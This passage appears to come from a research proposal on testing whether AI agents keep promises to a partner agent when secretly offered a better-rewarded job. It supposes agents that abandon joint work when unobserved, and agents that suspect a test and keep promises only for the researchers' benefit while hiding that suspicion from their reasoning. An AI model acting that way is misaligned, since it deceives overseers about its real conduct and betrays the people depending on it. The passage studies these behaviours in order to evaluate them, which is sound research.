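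A better test would reward an agent for leaving joint work when nobody is watching. Researchers could choose pairs in which each agent can do its own part alone, which would rule out weak programming ability as an explanation. One agent would promise in its own words to write the tests, and its partner would start work that depended on them. The first agent would then privately be offered a different job with a higher reward, with good reason to think nobody would find out if it accepted. A comparison agent would get the same task and offer without having promised anything.

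Suppose the agents stayed 80% of the time after promising and 75% of the time without a promise. The promise would account for only five percentage points, and the rest would be a general tendency to finish what they had started. If they stayed only 20% of the time without a promise, the promise would account for 60 points.

Researchers could then vary what the partner does:

| What happens | An agent that seeks reward | An agent trained to finish its task | An agent committed to its partner |
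|---|---|---|---|
| A better job appears | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| A better job appears and the partner says it may go | Leaves | Stays | May leave |
| A better job appears and a bystander says it may go | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| The partner falls behind | Helps if this pays | Keeps to its own tests | Helps |
| The tests turn out to be impossible | Stops | Stops | Tells the partner, then stops |

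The difference between the partner and the bystander matters most, because only the partner can release the agent from a joint commitment. An agent that treated them the same wouldn't be recognising its partner's authority, even if it had seemed loyal until then.

It would be hard to convince an agent that nobody was watching. Models are trained on descriptions of experiments like this one, and an agent that suspected a test might keep its promise for the researchers' benefit. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding the offer in an ordinary week of work and checking whether the agent's private reasoning mentioned being tested. An agent might still suspect a test without mentioning it, so a broken promise would be easier to interpret than a kept one.
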